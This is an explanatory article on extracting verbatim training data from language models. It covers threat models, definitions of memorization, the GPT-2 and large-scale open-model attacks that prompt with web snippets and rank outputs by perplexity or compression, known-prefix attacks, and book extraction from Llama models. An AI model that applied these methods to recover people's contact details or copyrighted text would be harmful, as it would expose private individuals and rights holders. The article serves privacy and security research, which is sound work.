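# Verbatim extraction of training data from language models: what each attack assumes about the attacker

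## What an extraction attack is and what its threat model must specify

Training data extraction is the recovery of passages from a language model's training text by someone who can use the model but usually cannot see that text. A large language model learns from billions or trillions of words of web pages, books and code. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar and common facts, but its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) also store some passages so exactly that the model can reproduce them word for word. This creates a privacy problem when a passage contains someone's home address from a scraped web page, and a copyright problem when it comes from a novelist's book.

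An extraction rate means little without a description of the attacker. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, extracted hundreds of verbatim sequences from GPT-2. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, put the share of GPT-2's training set that this attack verifiably recovered at about 0.00001 percent, while tests on many other models had found roughly 1 percent of the training set memorized. The two figures differ by a factor of 100,000, and they come from different models, but the experimenters also had different access to training data. Those who found 1 percent prompted each model with real openings from its training set and checked the outputs against that set, whereas the GPT-2 team had to guess at prompts and search the web for matches.

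### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 50 tokens are about 37 English words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, for which the most likely token after "once upon a" is "time". A decoding scheme then selects one token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

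Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the output varies between runs. Users can often adjust sampling through settings such as top-k and temperature. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most likely tokens (researchers often set k to 40) and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. A high temperature flattens the distribution, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, and a low temperature sharpens it. A temperature close to zero is effectively greedy decoding.

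The probability that sampling produces one particular passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it in place. For a 50-token passage after a given prompt:

p = Pr(token 1 | prompt) × Pr(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × Pr(token 50 | prompt, tokens 1 to 49)

A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that if every token has a probability of 90 percent, which is very high for ordinary prose, a 50-token passage has a probability of only about 0.5 percent and a 100-token passage about 0.0027 percent. Conversely, if a 50-token passage has a probability of one in a thousand, the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities is about 87 percent.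 Text almost never reaches that level just by being good English. When a passage from the training data does, the model has nearly always memorized it, and Cooper and colleagues use one in a thousand as their threshold for concluding that it has.

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text as likely as possible. Carlini and colleagues point out that the perfect solution to that task would be to memorize what follows every opening in the training set. Real models stay far from that solution for most of their data, and nobody fully understands why they come close to it for certain passages.

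Greedy decoding can miss training passages that sampling would reveal. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) prompted Pythia 12B, an open research model, with the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Greedy decoding got the next 36 tokens right, but the true 37th token was only the second likeliest, so it chose the likeliest one instead and never returned to the passage. Top-k sampling produced the whole 50-token continuation 16.2 percent of the time, because after the true 37th token, the true token was again the likeliest at every step. A greedy test would have classified the passage as safe, although a user who sampled six or seven continuations would probably have seen it.

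### Four terms that are easy to confuse

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) uses the toy example of a training set that contains the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789".

Memorization is a property of a model's weights. A model has memorized the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789" if it gives "555-6789" an unusually high probability after "My phone number is", whether or not anyone ever types those words. Extraction is when someone deliberately gets the model to output memorized text, for example by typing those four words to obtain the number. Regurgitation is when the model outputs memorized text whether or not the user intended it, as when someone drafting a note to a plumber types the same words and a stranger's number appears. Carlini and colleagues found a real case in 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published to showcase GPT-3, at least one of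 which contained a memorized training example. Cooper and Grimmelmann, who drew these distinctions for a debate about whether a model is legally a copy, call regurgitation a symptom of memorization, which happens earlier, during training.

In membership inference, unlike extraction, the attacker already has the sentence and wants to know whether it was in the training set. A successful attack answers that question but reveals no new text. Carlini and colleagues call membership inference the least revealing form of privacy attack.

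Membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a given text, is a poor proxy for extraction, because it can fail on models that still reproduce their training text. Researchers score membership tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen outside text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that even a strong attack stayed below 0.7 on models trained in the usual way. *CheckMIABench* (2026) ran current attacks on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with a carefully cleaned division between training and outside text, and none did significantly better than 0.5. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless showed that hundreds of thousands of passages can be extracted from Pythia models.

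*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) explains why a text can be vulnerable to membership inference but not to extraction, or the reverse. Membership inference depends on the ratio between the text's probability under this model and its probability under a model that wasn't trained on it. Extraction depends on the text's absolute probability. A famous line that any model would complete is easy to extract but gives a weak membership signal. If training raises a line's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the membership signal is strong, but the line is still too unlikely to extract.

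Extraction attacks still use membership tests to filter candidates. The GPT-2 attack generated a lot of text and then ranked it by how likely it was to be training data, which is why the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes extraction as reducible to membership inference. This kind of filter only has to catch extreme cases. *CheckMIABench* leaves open the possibility that the tests work on some subsets of the data, even though they fail on average.

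A model's output can match its training data without being extracted from it. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence that happens to be in the training set, the output matches the training data, but the text came from the prompt. This case is a problem for the formal definition that Carlini and colleagues started from, under which a string is extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. A prompt that says "Repeat the following sentence" and then gives the string would make any string extractable. Forbidding exact repetition does not help, since the prompt can ask for the sentence in lower case instead. Carlini and colleagues therefore used only short prompts, which leave no room to include the passage.

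### Extractable and discoverable memorization

Later work mostly uses two definitions from Nasr and colleagues. Here, X is the training set and Gen(p) is what the model generates from a prompt p.

A passage x in X is *extractably memorized* if an adversary without access to X can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.

A passage x is *discoverably memorized* if X contains some text p followed directly by x, and Gen(p) = x.

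The first definition allows any prompt but restricts who may write it. Under the second, the prompt must be the passage's true opening, so in general only someone who already has the text can run the test. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* had introduced a version of this test that specifies the length of the opening, in which a string is "extractable with k tokens of context" if greedy decoding produces it after the k tokens that precede it in training. "Extractable" there means what Nasr and colleagues call "discoverable", which often confuses readers of the older papers. The usual setting is a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, but Hayes and colleagues note studies with prefixes of 32 tokens and of up to 500.

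The known-prefix test for discoverable memorization is often described as an upper bound on what an attacker could extract, but it gives a fairly good picture of the risk rather than a strict limit. Nasr and colleagues checked this on GPT-Neo 6B, whose training data are public. Of the sequences they compared, 5,010 were discoverable. Their attack, which did not deliberately use training text, extracted 1,799 of these, a little over a third, along with 618 sequences that the test had missed. They suspect the test missed them because it used greedy decoding, for the reason that the Pythia example illustrates. The text surrounding a prefix can matter too, and a test on isolated prefixes leaves it out. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) therefore measures a suffix's probability both after the prefix alone and with surrounding context added.

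### Why 50 tokens

A model's output can match short strings in its training data by accident, such as six words that also occur somewhere in a trillion words of text. To measure how long accidental matches can get, Nasr and colleagues used news articles written after RedPajama, one of the largest public training sets, was complete, so none of the articles could have been in it. Excluding direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that figure to be safe and counted an extraction as successful only if the output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens found verbatim in the training set. They also required the string to have high entropy, which rules out runs of blank space and lists of numbers.

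The rule avoids false alarms well, as they designed it to, but it doesn't measure harm. Fifty tokens of a software licence count as much as fifty tokens of somebody's email signature, and a phone number on its own doesn't count at all because it is far shorter. For this reason, Liu and colleagues leave the length open, to be set high for copyrighted paragraphs and low for personal identifiers.

Exact matching also undercounts extraction. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, prompted Meta's LLaMA 1 13B with a passage of *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.31 percent, while that continuation and two slight variants had a combined probability of 35.79 percent. A near-verbatim test accepts all three because it allows up to a stated number of tokens to be inserted,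 deleted or replaced. For another model, OLMo 2 32B, counting near-verbatim matches raised the share of extractable Wikipedia sequences from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

### What a threat model must fix

In computer security, a threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For extraction, it helps to be more specific and state five things: the attacker's aim, access to the model, budget, means of checking the output, and knowledge of the text.

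An attacker wants either a particular text or any training text. Carlini and colleagues tried to extract any training text they could from GPT-2 and counted what they recovered. A publisher testing for one novel, or a stalker looking for one address, has a much harder task, and an attack that yields thousands of random passages may be useless to either of them.

An attacker's access can range from only the text of replies to the full weights. An attacker with the weights can compute the probability p of a known passage exactly, in a single pass and without generating anything, while one who sees only replies has to estimate it by querying the model repeatedly. Commercial interfaces fall in between. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the interfaces for GPT-4 and Gemini returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, Claude's returned none but let users adjust the decoding, and GPT-5's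 allowed neither. Attackers may also have access to more than one model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) combined several prompts with several sizes and training stages of the same model and extracted up to twice as much.

An attacker can have a model's weights without knowing its training data. Meta, for example, released LLaMA's weights but kept the training data private. NIST uses "white-box" for attacks that assume both, so it would call an attack on a model like LLaMA "gray-box". That label alone doesn't show whether the attacker lacks the weights or the data.

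The attacker's budget is mostly a number of queries. If one query yields a passage with probability p, then n independent queries yield it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Hayes and colleagues base a measure, (n, p)-discoverable extraction, on this formula. The *Gatsby* passage has a 14.31 percent chance of appearing per query, so 20 queries give a 95 percent chance of success. A passage at the one-in-a-thousand threshold takes about 3,000. Liu and colleagues use the same idea to define a standard for defenders, which an interface meets at level b if every black-box attacker needs at least 2^b queries, on average, to obtain any protected string of a given length. Attackers who will take any training text count their budget in tokens generated, which need not be expensive. Nasr and colleagues tested an OpenAI model priced at $0.002 per thousand tokens. Generating a billion tokens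 would have cost $2,000, which they found too much, so they extrapolated from a smaller sample.

Whether an attacker can tell that an attack worked depends on how they can check the output, because memorized and invented text can be equally fluent. The team that attacked GPT-2 searched Google by hand for strings from 1,800 candidate outputs, then asked OpenAI to confirm the matches. Nasr and colleagues automated the search by indexing the training sets of open models and, for models with secret data, using nine terabytes of public web text as a stand-in. A match in the stand-in is strong evidence that the output is training text, but an unmatched passage may still come from a training source outside the nine terabytes, so the resulting figures are lower bounds. Nasr and colleagues concluded that earlier attacks had worked far better than anyone could tell, and that most of the gap between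 extractable and discoverable memorization had come from the difficulty of recognising training text. Some attackers don't face this difficulty, such as a publisher who has the book to compare with or a thief who can try out a credit card number.

### What the attacker knows of the text

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested five levels of attacker knowledge on the same models, from no prompt at all to the true first 50 tokens of a training document. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) uses another level, between knowing the kind of text and knowing how each passage begins. The attacker has a short phrase from the start of a book, then repeatedly asks the model to continue.

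| What the attacker knows | What the prompt contains | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the marker that opens a document | Carlini and colleagues; Barmina and colleagues |
| The language | One common word, such as "The" | Barmina and colleagues |
| Everyday sentences in that language | A sentence from a public collection | Barmina and colleagues |
| The kind of text in the training set (near-distribution prompt) | 5 to 10 tokens of web text; 5 tokens of Wikipedia; a sentence from a similar but unseen source | Carlini and colleagues; Nasr and colleagues; Barmina and colleagues |
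| How the work begins | A short phrase from the start of a book, then requests to continue | *Extracting books from production language models* |
| How each passage begins (known-prefix attack) | The true preceding tokens, usually 50 | *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*; Cooper and colleagues |

Near-distribution prompts sit in the middle because the attacker has to guess what the training data looks like but doesn't need a copy of it. For most models the guess is easy, because the developer scraped the web and so the attacker can use web text. Barmina and colleagues scored how similar each prompt was in meaning to 10,000 random training documents. They found that their near-distribution sentences were slightly closer to the training data than everyday sentences were, but further from it than real training sentences.

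These boundaries are a little blurred. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their web snippets might overlap with GPT-2's training set, but argued that the overlap could not matter much because each prompt was only 5 to 10 tokens long. Barmina and colleagues removed every prompt that appeared in full in the training data, which eliminated 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences for one corpus, the six-trillion-token Dolma 3. With a model trained on that much text, a person who types an ordinary sentence has a fair chance of entering training data by accident.

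An attacker who knows more does not always extract more text. In the same experiments, the known-prefix attack, which prompts the model with the true opening of a passage, extracted far more training text than natural sentences of either kind. But using no prompt, or one common word, extracted about as much as the known-prefix attack, or more, for three of the four pairings of model and corpus. Most of the text extracted this way was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the training data. An attacker who knows nothing about the training data can therefore extract a lot of text, but needs to know the opening of a passage to choose what to extract.

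## Prompting with ordinary web text: GPT-2 and the open models

An attacker who knows only that a model was trained on web text can prompt it with a few words from the web, let it write, and look for training data in the output. Carlini and colleagues developed this attack on GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text from pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI had published the model but not the text, so the team couldn't accidentally tailor the attack to its training data. They assumed the attacker could see the probability of each token but not the weights, and would accept any training text.

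### Generating and ranking samples from GPT-2

In the simplest version of the attack, the team gave GPT-2 only the marker that opens a document and sampled 200,000 passages of 256 tokens each. They ranked these by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ))

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ that of the second token given the first, and so on. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 1 if every token has a probability of 1. Memorized text should therefore have a low perplexity.

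The passages with the lowest perplexity included memorized text, such as the whole of the MIT software licence, but the method had two faults. The samples were too alike, and several hundred of them contained the same user guidelines from the streaming site Vaughn Live. Many other top-ranked passages weren't memorized and just repeated a single phrase ("I love you. I love you..."), which is easy for a language model to predict.

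To get more varied samples, the team tried two other ways of starting them. One began at a temperature of 10 and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens, so that GPT-2 began with unusual text but could stay on a memorized passage once it reached one. The other prompted GPT-2 with 5 to 10 tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" weeded out repetitive text by comparing GPT-2's perplexity on each passage with a second measure of predictability. One such measure was the passage's size after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Repeated phrases and memorized news stories both have low perplexity, but repeated phrases compress much further. Two more rankings used smaller versions of GPT-2, which have less room to memorize, so a passage that only the large model predicts well may be memorized. Another compared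 each passage's perplexity with that of a lower-case copy, and the last used the lowest perplexity in any 50-token stretch.

Counting perplexity alone, there were six rankings, which the team combined with the three ways of sampling to make 18 combinations. From each combination they picked 100 of the top 1,000 passages. They searched Google by hand for all 1,800 and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data, which confirmed 604 distinct training passages. In the best combination, web prompts ranked by compression, 67 of the 100 candidates were training data. The ranking mattered more than the prompt. For text generated with no prompt, 59 of the 100 candidates ranked by compression were training data, compared with only 9 of those ranked by perplexity alone. Some later ranking methods need more access. *AttenMIA* (2026) keeps the Common Crawl prompts but ranks the continuations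 by attention signals inside the model, which only an attacker with the weights can read.

Most of the 604 passages were dull text such as news stories, error logs, licences and lists. But 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some passages were also very rare in the training data. One random string of 87 characters appeared ten times, all in a single document.

When the team gave GPT-2 the same short web prompts again, they couldn't reliably reproduce any of the 273 passages those prompts had yielded. When they supplied all the text up to the start of the memorized part, nearly every passage came back. So the trigger was mostly an opening that GPT-2 had generated by chance after the prompt, rather than the prompt itself. An attacker who doesn't know how a passage begins can make up for it by generating a lot of text until the model happens to produce the beginning.

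### Checking a billion tokens

The GPT-2 team generated 600,000 samples but could check only 1,800 of them. Nasr and colleagues used the same attack but checked the output differently. They downloaded 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, picked random five-token snippets, and had each model write one continuation per snippet until it had produced a billion tokens. They then searched the output for every 50-token sequence that also appeared in the training set.

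Scanning terabytes of text for each stretch would take far too long, so the researchers used a suffix array, which works like the index of a book. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. The suffixes of "banana", in alphabetical order, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The array stores only the positions where they start, counting from zero: 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. Any string that occurs in the text is the beginning of some suffix. To look for "nan", a computer compares it with the suffix in the middle of the sorted list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. Each step halves the list, so searching a trillion tokens takes only about 40 steps.

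For models with secret training data, Nasr and colleagues searched a nine-terabyte substitute built from four public training sets (the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma). Its suffix array took up 45 terabytes, so they had to split it into 32 parts that would each fit in memory. Building the array and running every search in the paper took three weeks on one large machine.

This kind of check has since become much faster, and it is no longer the obstacle for models with public training data. *Infini-gram* (2024) built suffix arrays for five trillion tokens and kept them on disk during searches, which reduces the memory needed. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's replies with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds per reply. Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to index the six trillion tokens of Dolma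 3, but the index can be reused for any number of searches.

A match still has to be long enough to be evidence of memorization, because a good model can complete some sentences it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and of 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With greedy decoding, the model got the next 10 tokens exactly right for 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.84 percent of the newer ones, so roughly 24 percent of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the second figure came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. This test therefore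 supports the 50-token rule.

### How much the models gave up

Nasr and colleagues checked the output of the first nine models below against the models' public training sets, and the output of the rest against the nine-terabyte substitute.

| Model | Generated tokens that lie in a 50-token match | Distinct 50-token strings found (millions) | Estimated total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE 3B | 0.772% | 1.60 | 7.23 |
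| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 1.438% | 2.90 | 11.33 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.160% | 0.37 | 2.11 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.236% | 0.44 | 2.60 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.220% | 0.59 | 3.56 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 0.81 | 4.37 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated data | 0.578% | 0.84 | 4.15 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1.28 | 6.76 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated data | 0.596% | 1.31 | 6.76 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.294% | 0.63 | 3.27 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.789% | 2.93 | 16.72 |
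| Mistral 7B | 0.515% | 1.32 | 7.72 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.069% | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.122% | 0.20 | 1.29 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.135% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.031% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.094% | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 0.852% | not given | 1.79, from a sample 25 times smaller |

The percentage alone can mislead, because a model that wrote the same licence ten thousand times would score high and reveal almost nothing. Counting distinct strings avoids that problem, but it counts overlapping strings separately, and a 60-token passage contains eleven different 50-token strings. For GPT-Neo 6B, 0.220 percent of a billion tokens is 2.2 million tokens, enough for only 44,000 separate 50-token passages, yet the count is 591,475. The counts are good for comparing models, but they don't measure how many documents or passages were extracted.

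Within each family, larger models leaked more distinct strings. The amount of training also matters. Nasr and colleagues point out that Meta trained LLaMA for longer than is efficient for its size, which reduces the compute needed to run a model of a given quality, and that OPT had too little training for its size. The OPT models leaked little and also perform poorly on standard tests.

Comparisons between models whose training data is secret are less certain, because the substitute may resemble one model's training set more than another's. Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B are the same size and about equally capable, but the attack extracted 13 times as many distinct strings from Mistral. Nasr and colleagues doubt that a mismatch in the data could explain a gap that large. One of the four sets in the substitute is part of Falcon's training data, so poor coverage probably doesn't explain Falcon's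 low count. The substitute does miss a lot, though. In the same paper's attack on ChatGPT, it matched 70 of 494 outputs, while a manual web search matched 150.

### Why the GPT-2 attack had looked weak

The table includes GPT-2, so the old and new results can be compared on the same model. The 2020 attack confirmed 604 passages. Estimates of their share of the training set are very rough. Nasr and colleagues put it at 0.00001 percent, and *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* puts it at 0.00000015 percent. Using the same kind of short prompt and an automatic check, the new attack extracted 165,628 distinct strings.

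Part of the increase came from generating more text and part from counting overlapping strings, but the old samples must have contained far more training text than anyone found. The team had examined 0.3 percent of those samples, which totaled about 154 million tokens. If 0.135 percent of the tokens lay in 50-token matches, as in the later experiment, the samples held around 200,000 tokens of verifiable training text. This estimate is rough because the prompts and sampling settings differed.

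The result fits Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that earlier attacks failed mostly at recognising training text rather than eliciting it. A low extraction count from someone without access to the training data is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Nasr and colleagues were still finding new memorized strings at a nearly steady rate after generating several hundred billion tokens, so they had to estimate how many there were in total.

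Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking N fish, releasing them, later catching K fish, and counting the number L that have marks. The estimate is N × K / L, so if they mark 100 fish and later find 10 marked ones in a catch of 50, they estimate about 500 fish. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Applied to memorized strings, it would give an estimate that is far too low, because a model writes some strings thousands of times as often as others, and a second sample would consist mostly of the same frequent strings as the first.

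Good-Turing estimation doesn't need that assumption. In its basic form, the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the number of items seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a model has produced 1,000 memorized strings, counting repeats, and 300 of them have appeared only once, the next memorized string has about a 30 percent chance of being new. If nearly every string has appeared several times, there is probably little left to find. To look further ahead, Nasr and colleagues simulated the next draw with these probabilities, updated the counts as though it had happened, and repeated the process many times.

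The estimates in the last column of the table are too low. For GPT-Neo 6B, the estimate from a billion tokens was 3.56 million distinct strings, but the team found more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text. Three other estimators from ecology did worse, with predictions between 2.3 and 2.5 million. Good-Turing became accurate for this model only after about 500 million extracted examples, counting repeats.

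A small sample of output can rank models incorrectly by how much they leak. After a billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B had produced more distinct training strings than GPT-Neo 6B, and its estimated total was also higher. With much more text, Pythia's output began to repeat the same strings, and GPT-Neo overtook it. A developer who relies on a small sample could therefore choose the model that leaks more to an attacker who generates far more text.

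### What the true opening adds

Nasr and colleagues also used GPT-Neo 6B to compare web prompts with a known-prefix attack. They took 16,647 sequences from the Pile, the model's training set, and recorded which of the two methods recovered each one.

| | True prefix recovers it | True prefix fails |
|---|---|---|
| Web prompts recover it | 1,799 | 618 |
| Web prompts fail | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The true prefixes recovered 74 percent of what the web prompts did (1,799 of 2,417), while the web prompts recovered only about a third of what the true prefixes did. Each method found text that the other missed, but the true prefixes are the better choice for an auditor who can run only one test.

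The true prefixes also required generating far fewer tokens. They needed one 50-token continuation per sequence, or less than a million tokens for the whole sample, while the web prompts took several hundred billion. The web prompts also extracted a lot of other text, so the comparison overstates their disadvantage for an attacker who will take any training text, but it is about right for one who wants a particular passage.

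These shares don't apply to the Pile as a whole, because the sequences came from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, whose main sample deliberately includes as many heavily repeated sequences as rare ones. Prompting with true prefixes recovered 30 percent of the 16,647 sequences, compared with about 1 percent of the Pile overall. Some of the successes are also just predictable text. GPT-2, which was never trained on the Pile, could complete about 6 percent of the main sample, mostly number sequences and common phrases.

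An attacker who has the true prefix can also extract text that isn't repeated in the training data. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used the same generate-then-rank method, but started from true 50-token prefixes of passages that occur only once in the Pile. GPT-Neo 1.3B completed 37 percent of them when it followed a single continuation, and about 51 percent with beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at each step and extends the best. Yu and colleagues measured these rates on 1,000 passages set aside from a collection of 20,000. The rates are far above the roughly 1 percent for the whole Pile, which suggests that the collection isn't typical of it.

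### Near-distribution prompts on a DNA model

A five-token prompt from Wikipedia gives a model very little information, even if the model was trained on Wikipedia, as GPT-Neo and Pythia were. With longer prompts, it matters much more whether the text is in the training data or only resembles it. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked Evo 2 7B, a model that writes DNA one letter at a time and was trained on more than 8.8 trillion letters of public genomes. They split some of its training data, from plasmids and from viruses that infect bacteria, into two halves. They took prompts of 300 or 500 letters from one half and counted only matches with the other half as extraction. The attacker sees the model's output but not its probabilities, and doesn't know that the prompts are training data.

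An attacker who can't see the model's probabilities needs another way to spot memorized sequences. Mao and colleagues used Evo 2 to generate up to 30 continuations of each prompt, each 5,000 letters long. They looked for groups of at least eight nearly identical continuations, because agreement between random samples suggests memorization. They found 888 such groups, of which 85 matched at least 500 letters of the other half with 99 percent identity. After they removed repetitive sequences and those that matched more than one record, 22 remained.

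Perplexity would have been a poor way to find memorized sequences. In a separate experiment with greedy decoding, the lowest-perplexity continuation from each of 27 runs never matched the training data, and 26 of the 27 were too repetitive or too simple to pass the filters. GPT-2 had a similar problem with repeated phrases such as "I love you", but it is worse here because genomes are full of repeats.

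The experiment prompted Evo 2 with real training data, so it can't show how well an outsider would do with DNA that the model had never seen. This attacker is assumed to know less than one with a known prefix, who has the same kind of prompt and also knows that it comes from the training set. But that extra knowledge doesn't change the model's output for a given prompt.

The scoring, however, is stricter than in a known-prefix test. Even if Evo 2 continued the prompt's own genome perfectly, the result didn't count unless the other half contained a close relative. Close relatives are common in biology, so a match might be only a near-copy of a sequence the attacker already had. Mao and colleagues tested for this by searching the attacker's half for similar sequences. Of the 22 extractions, 11 had no counterpart there that was at least 99 percent identical. Lowering the threshold to 98 percent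 left only four, and three of those overlapped within a single virus record, leaving two separate stretches of DNA from about 2.7 million planned continuations. Even for these two, the study lacks the kind of comparison Cooper and colleagues recommend, which here would mean counting matches with related genomes that weren't in the training data.

Mao and colleagues didn't run a known-prefix attack on Evo 2 either, so the best evidence on which attacker is stronger comes from text. Barmina and colleagues extracted far less with sentences from outside the training data than with true prefixes. Longer true prefixes also extract more. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, GPT-Neo 6B completed 33 percent of the main sample when given 50 tokens of the real text and 65 percent when given 450. An attacker with near-distribution prompts is weaker for any given number of queries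 and can't choose which passages the model reproduces. With enough queries, though, that attacker can recover some passages that true prefixes miss, as happened with the 618 sequences from GPT-Neo 6B.

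## Completing a known opening: books in open-weight models

An attacker who has a model's weights and the exact opening of a passage doesn't need to guess at prompts. An attacker who also has the rest of the passage can compare the output with it directly instead of searching terabytes of text for matches. The standard test of this attack prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and counts a success if greedy decoding reproduces the other 50 exactly. Google and Meta, among others, report results from similar tests when they release models.

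The test makes only one attempt per passage, since greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt. But most users sample from the model, and they can repeat a prompt as often as they like.

### How many attempts a passage takes

Hayes and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no result with a number of attempts. Let q be the probability that one sampled continuation is exactly right, and let p be the overall chance of success that the attacker wants. By the earlier formula for repeated queries, the attacker needs

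1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p

or (1 − q)^n ≤ 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − q) ≤ log(1 − p). Since log(1 − q) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.01. For an even chance of at least one success, the number of attempts n must be at least log(0.5) / log(0.99), which is 68.97, so the attacker needs 69 attempts. A 95 percent chance takes 299 attempts. The first success takes 100 attempts on average, but there is still a 37 percent chance that the first 100 attempts all fail.

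A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts produce it at least once with probability p or more. This probability can be calculated without making the attempts. One pass through the model gives q, the probability that a single attempt produces the passage, and the probability of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − q)^n. Hayes and colleagues tested this by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, and the measured success rates matched the calculated ones.

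They then tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. The greedy test extracted 1.3 percent of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07 percent from Pythia 12B. With unlimited sampling, the rates would be 9.04 and 16.07 percent. These are the maximum rates because top-k sampling never selects a token outside the 40 most likely, so an email that contains such a token has a q of zero.

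No real attacker would reach those maximums. With 500,000 attempts per email, only 4.4 percent of the emails had a 90 percent chance of being extracted from the 2.8B model, about half the maximum. The greedy test can also overstate what a casual user would see. To match the number of emails it extracts, with at least an even chance of success on each, a user who samples needs more than 17 attempts per email.

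The two methods can rank models differently by how much they leak. The greedy test extracted more emails from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues measured extraction separately for each of 200 books on 14 open-weight models, because an average over thousands of random passages gives little information about any one book. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The team picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

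For each book, the study took the first 100 tokens, computed the probability of the last 50 given the first 50, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. The windows overlap because nobody outside Meta knows where its training process cut the text, and a window that starts a few words earlier or later can have a very different probability. The whole study took 394 days of processor time.

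The researchers summarised each book by its coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one 50-token continuation with a probability above some threshold. The table shows coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models' training data included Books3.

| Model | Book | Probability of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
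|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

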